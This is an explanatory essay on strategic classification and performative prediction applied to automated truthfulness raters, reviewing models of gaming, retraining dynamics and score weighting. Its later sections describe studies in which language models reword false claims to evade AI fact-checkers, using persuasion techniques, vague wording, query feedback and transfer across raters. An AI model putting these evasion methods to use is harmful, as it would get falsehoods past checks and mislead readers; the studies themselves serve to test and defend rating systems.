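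If an hour of studying adds only 1 mark to each, no weighting will work, because the student can get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some rule can induce the desired effort unless another mix of actions gives at least the same marks for less effort. They also show that whenever any grading scheme that rewards higher marks works, a simple weighted sum does too.

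A truthfulness rater could likewise combine two scores, one for agreement with the official data and one for being clear about which routes a figure covers. The mayor's corrected post would do well on both, but so would the misleading post about the number 12, which would impress voters more. Changing the weights can't fix this. The rater would need to check for something the misleading post lacks, such as the citywide average.

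Many ratings are pass or fail, so speakers have no reason to do more than they need to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) covers this case and people who don't fully understand the rule. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, model a series of increasingly difficult tests with increasing rewards. Each test can return no verdict when confidence is low, and at every stage people choose between improving and gaming the test.

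### Why the designer needs to know causes

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, the teacher knows which activities count as studying. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) point out in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that this is knowledge about cause and effect, which a designer may not have.

They imagine a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the policy will improve the applicants. But if good engineers just happen to contribute more, the policy will increase contributions but not skill. The company's records could look the same in both cases.

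Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule produces as people's average true quality after they respond to it minus their average true quality before. They say the rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive and gaming otherwise.

They then show that anyone who could always design a rule that encourages improvement could also discover causes. If two variables have a direct causal link and people can change only the first, the designer can find the link's direction by looking for a rule that would lead people to improve the second. The first variable affects the second if such a rule exists, and otherwise the effect must run the other way. Repeating this for every link would reveal the whole causal structure, which observational data generally can't do. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect.

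Good incentives are still possible, since experiments can reveal causes, and the paper says its results are "not hardness results per se". A rule can also use features that don't cause the outcome. For example, a link to a source doesn't make a claim true, but rewarding links could still help if the easiest way to find a convincing one is to check the facts.

The causal question is easier to answer for truthfulness ratings than for hiring, because the meanings of words answer part of it. Changing "a fifth" to "5%" can change whether a claim is true, while changing its tone usually can't. It is harder to predict which habits a rule will encourage. Careful people may cite more sources, but rewarding citations could lead careless people either to check their claims or only to collect links. A designer could find out by telling a random half of speakers that citations count toward their ratings,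 then having people check the claims of both halves.

### What it costs to reword a claim

The theory requires a cost for each change, which is hard to measure for text. Typing a different sentence takes almost no effort. When Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam, they treated the cost of a change as the revenue a spammer would lose by making it. A spammer can freely write a longer or shorter message, but removing the link or phone number may defeat its purpose. They set the cost coefficient at 1 for features such as links and 0.1 for features such as the number of words.

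The researchers acknowledged that these values were guesses. Their classifier still beat a standard one when the true costs differed from the assumed ones and when spammers gamed only a little.

By the same reasoning, correcting the mayor's claim, the kind of change a rater would like to encourage, removes most of the post's appeal. The speaker loses almost none of that appeal by rewording the claim without changing its meaning, or by switching to true statements about the number 12.

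Separable costs describe this loss of appeal fairly well, but other costs badly. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that under separable costs, moving between any two messages is free in at least one direction. That assumption is reasonable if the only cost is lost appeal, since moving to a more appealing message loses nothing. But neither direction is free between a vague claim and a precise one, because making the vague claim precise takes research and making the precise claim vague may weaken it.

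Language models have removed much of the labour of writing, and this can make written applications less useful to employers. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for work. It found that employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job before language models arrived, but not afterwards. The paper then used a model fitted to the data to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before language models arrived, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

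*Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh et al., 2025) tested how rewriting affects a résumé scorer. The researchers took 50 résumés from people in the right occupation and 50 from people in other occupations, and had several language models improve them without adding facts. For a product manager job, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 raised the scores of the unqualified group to the level of the qualified group's unedited résumés. GPT-3.5 and a Mixtral model made no significant difference on average.

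The results differ from the standard model in two ways. Rewriting takes so little effort that people will do it without knowing whether it will help, and its effect is partly random, since some résumés scored lower afterwards. The benefit was also limited, because rewriting a résumé again with the same model added little.

Cohen and colleagues propose that the employer also rewrite every résumé with a language model and consider both versions. They prove that this makes hiring fairer and more accurate when the employer's priority is to accept nobody unqualified. A truthfulness rater could do the same, which would reduce the advantage of a speaker with a better writing tool but would not help against paltering.

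Speakers may also change their ratings without meaning to. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) asked language models to edit academic claims in everyday ways, such as fixing the grammar or improving the flow, while keeping the meaning. Some kinds of rewriting still shifted the rater's estimate of how likely the evidence was to support the claim.

The cost of manipulation can also depend on the rule itself. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies this dependence and notes, for example, that lax oversight can make manipulation cheaper. If passing a particular rater became valuable enough, companies would presumably sell tools for it. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) models the money spent on manipulation as revenue for an AI industry, whereas earlier models treat it as lost.

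One response is to rely on features that rewriting can't change. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compared a classifier based on posts with one based on account behaviour, measuring the chance that each would give a random bot a higher bot score than a random human. Rewriting the bots' posts to match human habits in links, hashtags and capital letters cut this chance from 84% to 79% for the first classifier and left it at 98% for the second. The test didn't let the bots change their behaviour, which may be possible with more effort. An account's history is also weaker evidence of whether a claim is true than of whether the account is a bot, since a reliable speaker can post a false claim.

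### Speakers who take advice from a language model

The theory assumes that speakers find their best response, which few people could calculate. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested whether the theory still predicts behaviour when people ask a language model what to do. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each person should divide their effort among features such as education, income and debt. The prompts included the goal but not the scoring rule. The table compares the average rise in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the rise for simulated people who followed the theory.

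| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

GPT-5 achieved higher scores than the theoretical best response in hiring and law school. This is possible because the best response maximises the score minus a penalty for effort, and Xie and colleagues say that the models sometimes recommended more effort than the gain was worth. The models also spread effort more evenly. In hiring, the best response put nearly all the effort into computer skills, while GPT-5 divided most of it between computer skills and education.

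Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory is a reasonable stand-in for people who take a model's advice. That is fair for average scores in most of the settings, but not for loans, where advice from all three models achieved almost nothing. The loan results differed because the theory assigned most of the effort to having more real-estate loans, which raised the score but, by the researchers' assumption, had no effect on whether someone would repay. GPT-5 instead mostly recommended less debt and more income.

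In a version where repayment depended on a more complex formula than the lender's rule, GPT-5's advice raised people's true qualification by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the theory. But their scores rose by only 0.002, so the lender would hardly have rewarded them for improving.

The experiment did not involve rewriting text, so it provides little evidence about how well a model would reword a false claim. It also withheld the rule, whereas a speaker facing a public rater can often submit a draft, see the verdict and ask the model to try again. A model with that feedback could discover quirks like the one in the loan rule.

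## Retraining the rater and limiting the weight of its score

So far the designer has chosen a rule once, after working out how speakers would respond to each alternative. Few designers know speakers that well. In machine learning, designers usually retrain instead. They release a rule, collect the claims people make while it is in force, have someone check them, and refit the rule to the checked claims. Speakers then adapt to the new rule, and the designer retrains again. This cycle may never end, or it may settle on a rule that retraining no longer changes. Even that rule may be less informative than another the designer could have announced and kept.

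### Rules that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its standard form. Ordinary machine learning assumes that examples come from one fixed distribution, D. The paper replaces D with D(θ), the mix of true and false messages that appears once a rule with settings θ is in use. One such setting is how much the rule rewards a source link. Strategic classification is the special case in which speakers produce D(θ) by calculating their best responses to the rule.

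A prediction is performative if making it changes what happens. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologise" performs the act of apologising. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that performative prediction covers more than Goodhart's law. When a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down the road it predicts will be fastest and the road jams, the prediction fails although nobody tried to game it.

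Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of rule that a designer might aim for. A rule is stable if no other rule has a lower average error on the data that the stable rule produces. A rule is optimal if no other rule would have a lower average error when each is measured on the data it would itself produce. Only the test for optimality accounts for how speakers would respond to each alternative rule.

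Stability is much easier to check than optimality, because the designer only has to collect current claims, refit the rule, and see whether it changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that to check optimality, the designer would have to know how speakers would respond to every untried rule. In a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable rules to echo chambers, because the data such a rule generates never provide evidence against it.

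The survey also distinguishes reducing error by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, from reducing it by steering, which means moving the world to where prediction is easier. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate steering with a coin that has a 60% chance of landing heads, plus a quarter of a point for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 63.3% is stable because it is exactly right once published. If the forecast is 70%, the coin lands heads only 65% of the time, but the average squared error is slightly lower because publishing the forecast has made the coin more predictable.

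A truthfulness rater's accuracy figures could improve in the same way. If its rules push speakers towards claims that are easy to check, it will make fewer mistakes, but readers may learn no more than before about the claims they were unsure of.

### When retraining settles

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, studied an early version of this question: whether a public forecast can come true if people react to it. They showed that some forecast always can, provided that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. If both run from 0 to 1, a graph of the outcome against the forecast must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

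If a small change in the rater can abruptly change how speakers behave, there may be no setting that retraining would leave unchanged. Suppose a rater has one setting, from 0 to 1, for how far it trusts claims that carry a source link. If trust is 0.5 or more, liars add links and, in an extreme case, every linked claim is false. If trust is lower, only honest speakers add links, and every linked claim is true. A designer who starts at 0 finds that all the linked claims are true and raises trust to 1. The next batch of linked claims is all false, so the designer lowers trust to 0 again.

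Perdomo and colleagues use the abstract form of this example to show that a stable rule may not exist. The optimal setting is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every linked claim, while the designer who keeps retraining gets an error of 1 every time.

Their main theorem gives conditions that rule out such behaviour. Retraining converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the rule changes by one unit, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. The loss is the penalty for errors that the designer minimises in training. It curves upwards as the rule moves away from its best settings, and γ is its minimum curvature. When γ is large, the data clearly favour one rule over others close to it. The constant β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when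 the data or the rule change by one unit.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If ε is 0.2, β is 2 and γ is 1, each round leaves at most 40% of the distance, and five rounds leave at most about 1%. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions is dropped.

They also prove that stable and optimal rules are close together when ε is small. But ε can meet the theorem's condition and still be too large for this result to help much. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining reliably converges to the worst available rule whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

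### What later work adds

Beyond the threshold, a stable rule may exist but still be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-hard when εβ/γ is even slightly above 1. Computer scientists believe that PPAD-hard problems, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, have no efficient solution.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by randomizing over many rules instead of choosing one. They consider learning methods whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. If the designer runs such a method and then picks at random among all the rules it has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, and it becomes more stable the longer the method runs. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond,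 so it covers cutoffs and sudden jumps.

Many ordinary methods qualify, including gradient descent, which adjusts a rule in small steps. In the source-link example, keeping the old data is enough. If the designer refits to all the claims collected so far, instead of only the latest batch, trust goes from 0 to 1, then to 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4, and gradually approaches 0.5.

In that example the stable outcome is also good, but the theorem guarantees only stability. Similarly, Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible however people react, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

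*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) deals with strong feedback in another way. Suppose a video site predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, so that a video's watch time equals its quality, say 3 minutes, plus twice the prediction. If the first prediction is 0, retraining raises it to 3, then 9, then 21, and so on without limit.

Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions to the training objective. With a penalty of 4, each new prediction is a fifth of the latest watch time, so the predictions rise from 0.6 to 0.84 to 0.94 and settle at 1 minute. The prediction for every other video also settles at a third of that video's quality. The predictions are too low, but they rank the videos correctly. Engineers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty limits the feedback.

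The theorem requires part of the outcome to depend on the observed features in a way that the rule can't alter. For the video site, this is the relationship between a video's content and its quality. Gaming can break this kind of relationship. If liars start adding source links, claims with links become less likely to be true, so Hardt's guarantee doesn't carry over directly to a truthfulness rater.

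### A score that mixes truth with gaming ability

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a case where gaming does break the link. Their model is simple enough to solve by hand. In this model, β and γ have new meanings.

Each speaker's message has a true quality, η, which is also the score it would get if nobody had a reason to game. Each speaker has a gaming ability, γ, which covers skill, resources and willingness. The rater sees only the final score, *x*, and gives a rating of β*x* plus a constant, so β is the weight the rating places on the score. A speaker who raises the score from η to *x* pays

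(*x* − η)² / (2*m*γ),

where *m* is the manipulability of the score, or how easily speakers in general can raise it.

One more point of score adds β to the rating and costs an extra (*x* − η)/(*m*γ). The speaker keeps going until the two are equal, which gives

*x* = η + *m*βγ.

Speakers game more when the weight is higher. Suppose *m* is 1 and the weight is 0.5. A speaker with a true quality of 1 and a gaming ability of 0.2 scores 1.1, while one with a true quality of 0.5 and a gaming ability of 2 scores 1.5. The rater ranks the second speaker higher despite their lower true quality, and this error can't be detected from the scores alone.

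The designer wants ratings to match true quality, and measures the loss as the average squared difference between them. Frankel and Kartik split this loss into two parts. The first, lost information, is the error that would remain even if the rater gave the current scores the best possible weight. The second, misuse, is the additional error from using a different weight.

For the simplest numerical case, let *m* be 1, let η and γ each have a variance of 1, and let them be uncorrelated. Assume also that the constant in the rating corrects for the average amount of gaming, so that only differences between speakers matter. Measured from the averages, the error in a rating is

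β(η + βγ) − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η,

and the average squared error is therefore

loss = (1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to true quality, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming. The weight that best predicts quality from the scores produced under β is the covariance of score and quality divided by the variance of the score, or 1/(1 + β²). Even that weight leaves an error of β²/(1 + β²), because the scores have lost information about quality.

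| Weight on the score | Lost information | Misuse | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (optimum) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (naive) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A naive designer fits the rule to scores collected before anyone had a reason to game them. In those data, score and quality are identical, so the best weight appears to be 1. Once speakers respond to the rule, the loss is 1.00, which is no better than ignoring the score and giving everyone the average rating.

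The stable rule in this model is the fixed point, the weight that satisfies β = 1/(1 + β²), or about 0.68. This weight makes the best possible use of the scores it produces, so its misuse is zero and its entire loss of 0.32 comes from lost information. The optimum, which minimises the total loss, satisfies 2β³ = 1 − β. Its weight is about 0.59 and its loss is 0.29.

### Why the best rule underuses the score

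At the fixed point, misuse is at its minimum, so a small cut in the weight barely increases it. The same cut immediately reduces gaming. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.67 increases misuse by about 0.0004 and reduces information loss by about 0.006. Each further cut of the same size reduces information loss by about as much but adds more misuse than the one before, until the added misuse equals the reduction in information loss at a weight of 0.59.

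Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always below the fixed point when the designer cares only about true quality. If gaming ability and quality are uncorrelated, the best weight is at least about 79% of the fixed point, however manipulable the score, so the designer should reduce the weight by at most about a fifth.

The gain can be much larger if the least truthful speakers are also the best at gaming. This seems plausible for truthfulness ratings, and Frankel and Kartik suggest that it may hold for online sellers, because those who would buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. Frankel and Kartik show that in the extreme case, the fixed point can be almost as bad as ignoring the score, while the optimum is almost perfect. At such a fixed point, gaming makes the worst speakers' scores almost as high as the best speakers'.

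A designer who announces the optimal weight, 0.59, soon has a reason to raise it. Speakers game the score less under that weight, so their scores are more trustworthy, and the best weight for those scores is 0.74. If the designer switched to 0.74 and speakers didn't change their behavior, the loss would fall from 0.29 to 0.26. But speakers would respond to the new weight, and the loss would rise to 0.37, which is higher than at either the optimum or the fixed point.

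A review of the rater's recent performance will show only the possible improvement from 0.29 to 0.26. A routine test on fresh data would flag the optimal rule as badly fitted and due for replacement. The designer therefore needs commitment, the ability to keep to an announced rule even when another fits the data better.

### From retraining to a cycle

Suppose instead that the designer retrains after every round. With the same variances and no correlation, the new weight is the one that best fits the latest scores, so at each step

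β becomes 1/(1 + *m*²β²).

When *m* is 1, a designer who starts by ignoring the score next gives it a weight of 1, then 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73. The weight overshoots by less each time and settles at a fixed point of 0.68. Near that point, each round moves the weight to the other side and shrinks the remaining gap by about a third.

The swings are larger when scores are easier to manipulate. Retraining still converges for any *m* below 2, but above 2 it converges only if the designer starts exactly at the fixed point. For *m* = 3, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. When the weight is low, speakers have little reason to game the score, so their scores look reliable and the designer raises the weight. Speakers then game heavily, the scores become nearly useless, and the designer cuts the weight again.

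The loss is about 5.24 in the high-weight rounds and 0.76 in the low-weight rounds, an average of 3. Ignoring the score would give a loss of 1, so in this case repeated retraining produces three times the loss of having no rater. The fixed point, at a weight of 0.40, would give a loss of 0.60, and the optimum, at a weight of one-third, would give 0.56.

The designer can avoid most of this damage without promising speakers anything. If the designer refits to all the data collected so far, as in the example of source links, the weight gradually approaches 0.40.

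A penalty like Hardt's can do slightly better, although his theorem doesn't cover this model. If the designer adds λ times the square of the weight to the loss when retraining, the new weight is 1/(1 + λ + *m*²β²). For *m* = 3 and λ = 1, retraining no longer cycles and settles at a weight of exactly one-third, which is optimal. For *m* = 1, a penalty of about 0.35 leads to a weight of 0.59.

To choose the penalty, the designer has to know how manipulable the score is, and can work this out from one round of retraining. If the best weight for scores produced under a weight of 0.5 turns out to be 0.8, then *m*² is (1/0.8 − 1)/0.5², which is 1. This calculation assumes that the model is right, and in particular that gaming ability is unrelated to quality. The designer must still commit to the penalty, because a smaller one will always look better on recent data.

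Two further assumptions favour the designer. The first is that the designer can find out which of the new claims were true, which requires people to keep checking claims by some means that speakers can't game. The second, made in the basic theory, is that the same rule always produces the same data, whatever rules came before it. But a speaker who has learned how to reword a false claim won't forget when the designer goes back to an earlier rule.

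### Showing readers only the total

Often one party produces a rating and another acts on it. A social media platform might buy ratings from an outside company and use them to decide how far to demote each post. Even if the company wants a low weight on an easily gamed feature, the platform will raise that weight whenever the feature looks reliable, and speakers will expect it to.

In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) proposes that the company withhold the separate features and publish only one combined score. The company gives some features less weight than the data would justify, typically those that speakers differ most in their ability to game, and gives others more. The combined score has to be right on average, or readers would adjust it. A reader who knows all this would like to reweight the features but can't, because the score doesn't reveal them.

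In Ball's running example, two features measure quality equally well, but the standard deviation of speakers' gaming ability is twice as large on the second. Solving Ball's equations gives the following weights and errors.

| What the reader can do | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| See both features, with no gaming | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| See both features | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
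| See only the combined score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| See both features and commit to a rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

A reader who could see the features behind the combined score would change the weights to about 0.335 and 0.289. Hiding the features prevents this but helps little here. Gaming adds about 0.044 to the error, and the combined score removes just over 1% of that. Even full commitment removes only about 5%. The benefit depends on how much the features differ, and it vanishes if they are alike in Ball's sense. It also vanishes if there is only one feature, because a reader can recover the feature from a linear score.

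Under Ball's remedy, the company also has to make the commitment instead of the reader, and must keep using weights that its own data contradict. The remedy has a drawback that the model leaves out. A rater that hides the reasons for its scores can't link each score to its sources, which Full Fact requires its tools to do, so a speaker with an unfairly low score would have nothing specific to dispute.

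### A field experiment in Kenya

The economists Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsung Knight tested a rule of this kind with people in Kenya. According to Ball, they estimated the parameters of a model similar to his, in which the designer can commit to a rule. The rule that the model recommended, which accounted for manipulation, did better than one trained as if nobody would manipulate their behaviour.

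This is important support for the theory because it suggests that designers can estimate the costs of manipulation well enough to benefit from the estimates. But the experiment used the naive rule as its comparison. In the numerical example above, moving from the naive weight to the optimum cuts the loss from 1.00 to 0.29, while moving from the fixed point cuts it only from 0.32 to 0.29. Improving on a naive rule is therefore much easier than improving on one that the designer has retrained until it settled. The participants were also changing their behaviour, which may take more effort than rewording a claim.

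### Equal gamers, competing raters and claims that are simply false

The case for underusing the score depends on speakers differing in gaming ability. If they all had a gaming ability of 1, then with *m* = 1 and a weight of 1, everyone would add one point, and the rater could subtract it to recover every message's true quality. Similarly, when the cost of gaming was uniform in the threshold model, raising the cutoff restored the original sorting.

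Language models may well narrow the gap in speakers' skill at rewording, but they won't make gaming ability equal, because in this model it includes willingness. Speakers who refuse to game have an ability of zero whatever tools they have, so their scores fall further behind as the tools become more powerful. Frankel and Kartik also show that when scores have a maximum, even equally able gamers can bunch together at the top, and that giving the score less weight helps there too.

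A rater with competitors may be unable to commit to giving a score less weight. In Frankel and Kartik's example, a college that deliberately gives test scores too little weight admits weaker students than its rivals do, while applicants keep cramming because other colleges still rely on the scores. Frankel and Kartik expect competing institutions to end up at the fixed point, and they suggest that improving on it may take government intervention or collusion.

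Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same limit in terms of performative power, which is how much a firm can change people's behaviour by changing its predictions. In a simple model of firms offering interchangeable services, two competitors are enough to reduce each one's power to zero. A firm with no performative power can only fit its rule to the data it finds. One of several chatbots rating the same public claims may be close to this position. A platform that applies a single rater to every post is closer to a monopoly, as is an AI developer that uses one rater in training. Ball leaves open whether competing scorers could preserve any of the benefit of a combined score.

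Frankel and Kartik also assume that all of speakers' effort is gaming. If a higher weight led some speakers to check their facts, lowering it would discourage fact-checking as well as gaming. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that their conclusion could reverse when the designer values the effort itself.

The model's continuous scale is its hardest part to apply to truthfulness. Quality can take any value, and the rating rises linearly with the score. That may suit a speaker's overall record or a long article with many claims, but a single claim is often just true or false. Suppose true claims naturally score 1, false ones score 0, and gaming always adds less than a full point. Then a claim is true exactly when it scores at least 1. The scores still contain all the information about which claims are true, but a linear rule would make errors, and the formulas above would count some information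 as lost. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge in their 2020 slides on the model that nonlinear rules can typically do better.

But passing every claim that scores at least 1 changes what speakers gain from gaming the score. A false claim that stopped at 0.7 under the straight-line rule may now be worth pushing to 1. A cutoff also brings back the sudden jumps that can leave retraining with no stable rule to settle on. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that in the standard model with perfectly rational speakers, stable rules disappear as soon as some fraction of people don't act strategically. They describe an alternative in which people's responses include some random error, which smooths out the jumps and makes predictions about whether retraining will settle more dependable.

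## Laboratory tests of reworded false claims

Frankel and Kartik's model treats gaming ability as a number, and researchers can estimate something like it for truthfulness ratings. They reword false claims that a rater has rejected and measure the share that then pass, called the evasion rate. A rewording that still asserts the original falsehood is called a proposition-preserving rewrite.

Published evasion rates range from almost zero to almost 100%. Much of the spread comes from differences in how many attempts the speaker gets, what evidence the rater has, and how much a rewrite may change the original claim.

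### Fifteen kinds of persuasion

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a small language model rewrite claims using techniques common in propaganda, such as slogans, appeals to patriotism and deliberately vague wording. They started with 23 techniques, checked 30 rewrites of each against the evidence, and dropped eight that too often changed whether a claim was true or made it impossible to check.

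The claims came from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a related test set with longer claims and evidence that includes tables and lists. RoBERTa, a small text classifier from 2019, and two larger chat models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each judged whether the claims were true or false. The researchers trained all three models on other claims from the same test sets. Each model judged the claims once without evidence and once with the correct evidence supplied, to simulate a search that never fails.

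The researchers simulated two speakers. One picks a technique at random, while the other tries all 15 and keeps the version that misleads the rater most. The table gives RoBERTa's results on FEVER. The last four rows cover only claims that RoBERTa judged correctly in their original wording.

| | Claim only | With correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original claims | 81.4% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy after swapping in synonyms | 75.5% | 84.5% |
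| Accuracy after a random technique | 68.2% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy on the worst of 15 versions | 4.3% | 16.4% |
| False claims that pass, random technique | 30.6% | 7.0% |
| False claims that pass, worst version | 99.6% | 75.9% |
| True claims rejected, random technique | 21.7% | 39.2% |
| True claims rejected, worst version | 99.8% | 100% |

The other two raters lost about as much accuracy on average. So did a version of Llama-3-8B with no training on these test sets. Its accuracy on FEVER with evidence fell from 89.3% to 77.1% and then to 15.3%, so the weakness is not just a side effect of the training.

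Accuracy is a poor measure of what a dishonest speaker gains. When RoBERTa had evidence, a random technique lowered its accuracy by 18 points, but only 7% of false claims passed. Most of the loss came from rejecting true claims. Honest speakers have no reason to look for the worst wording of a true claim, so the 100% in the last row matters only if somebody else rewrites their claims to discredit them. The 39% is more troubling, because campaigners and advertisers put true claims into slogans too. A rater that penalizes persuasive language burdens honest people, as a stricter cutoff does.

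The rise from 7% to 76% comes largely from the number of attempts. When RoBERTa had evidence, individual techniques got between 1% and 38% of false FEVER claims past it. If the techniques succeeded independently, a speaker who tried all 15 would find a passing version for about 74% of false claims, close to the measured 76%. On FEVEROUS, the same calculation gives 57%, but the measured rate was 43%. The speaker would need only the rater's 15 verdicts, not its internal scores, to learn whether any version passes. Anyone who can query a rater freely is therefore closer to the second speaker than to the first.

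The 76% figure probably overstates how many false claims pass as true. When the researchers checked a random sample of rewrites made with the 15 techniques, 90% kept the original verdict, 8% had become unverifiable and under 2% had reversed. But the second speaker keeps whichever of 15 versions the rater scores as truest, so its rewrites are more likely than a random sample to have become closer to the truth. Some of the original labels are also wrong. The paper lists the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record as a false claim that passed, but the evidence printed beside it confirms the claim.

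### Why vague wording works

Vague wording was the most effective technique when RoBERTa was given evidence. It got 38% of false FEVER claims past RoBERTa, compared with 73% when the model was given only the claim.

In one example, the original claim was that the Malaysian plover, a shorebird, incubates its eggs for 50 days. According to the evidence, incubation takes about 30 days. The rewrite changed "50 days" to "approximately one and a half months" and the bird's name to "the species". RoBERTa rejected the original and accepted the rewrite.

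These changes affect two stages of the pipeline. During retrieval, the bird's name is the best clue to the right page. Leite and colleagues measured what share of the necessary evidence appeared among the top five search results. On FEVER, vague wording reduced this share by 53 percentage points for a keyword search engine and by 42 points for one that matches texts by meaning. The average reductions across techniques were 17 and 8 points, respectively.

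Vagueness also makes the verdict harder when the rater already has the right page. "About 30 days" on the page plainly contradicts a claim of "50 days", but to reject "approximately one and a half months", the rater must convert the units and decide how wide a range "approximately" covers. Repetition, the next most effective technique on FEVER, also worked mainly at the verdict stage. It got 25% of false claims past RoBERTa but hardly affected retrieval, because it mostly reuses words already in the claim.

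Evidence protects best against rhetoric that changes the subject. Attacks on somebody's reputation and other distractions got 12% to 31% of false FEVER claims past RoBERTa when the model was given only the claim, but at most 4% when it was also given evidence.

Leite and colleagues suggest that richer evidence would protect more, since vague wording succeeded only 15% of the time on FEVEROUS, where raters get more evidence for each claim. However, slogans succeeded more often on FEVEROUS (18%) than on FEVER (7%). FEVEROUS claims are also about three times as long, which gives the rater more details to catch, so the comparison can't show how much of the protection came from the evidence.

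### Raters that search the web

Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, tested raters that search the web. They used 1,642 real-world claims, about half of them true. A system of AI agents revised each claim in response to verdicts from a stand-in rater, GPT-4o with web search. The revisions misdirected the search, made the reasoning harder, or turned a simple claim into one that takes several steps to check.

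The researchers then tested whether the rewrites also worked against three other fact-checking systems. The success rate in the table is the share of rewrites that both met the paper's conditions for keeping the meaning and produced a wrong verdict.

| Rater | Accuracy on original claims | Accuracy on rewrites | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | 90.5% | 57.4% | 36.6% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% |
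| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% |

The success rate on DEFAME was 86% of the rate on the stand-in, and the rates on HiSS and LEMMA were about half the stand-in's. A speaker can therefore test rewordings on one rater and use them against another, so limiting queries to the second rater gives only partial protection. Cruder changes, such as swapped characters and phonetic spellings, succeeded 4% to 12% of the time.

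These success rates combine false claims that passed with true claims that failed, so they are not evasion rates. They also don't show how often one rewrite fools several raters at once, which a designer would need to know before relying on a panel.

The stand-in's accuracy may have fallen partly because rewording made existing fact-checks harder to find, rather than because its reasoning was weak. Ou and colleagues note that its searches often found fact-checking articles that contained the original claim and a verdict. If a rewrite no longer matches such an article, the rater must work out the answer for itself. As in the PolitiFact experiment, accuracy on previously checked claims overstates how well the rater would do on new ones.

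*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) showed that a speaker needs little feedback. Its method received only "true" or "false" verdicts and used about ten queries per claim. It succeeded 46.9% of the time on average against four raters, including two services that outside users can query. Earlier methods succeeded at most 26.6% of the time.

### Whether the falsehood survives

A rewrite can also pass because it no longer makes the false claim. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B rewrite each of 400 false claims from FEVER in five ways, with no feedback from a rater. Their program splits the original claim into its parts, including details such as dates, places and quantities, and checks whether each can still be recovered from the rewrite. The rewrite may add material but must keep every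 part of the claim.

In one example, the false claim was that the 2007 film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010. Mistral-7B's rewrite passed, but it replaced 2010 with the correct year and added a rumour about filming in 2005.

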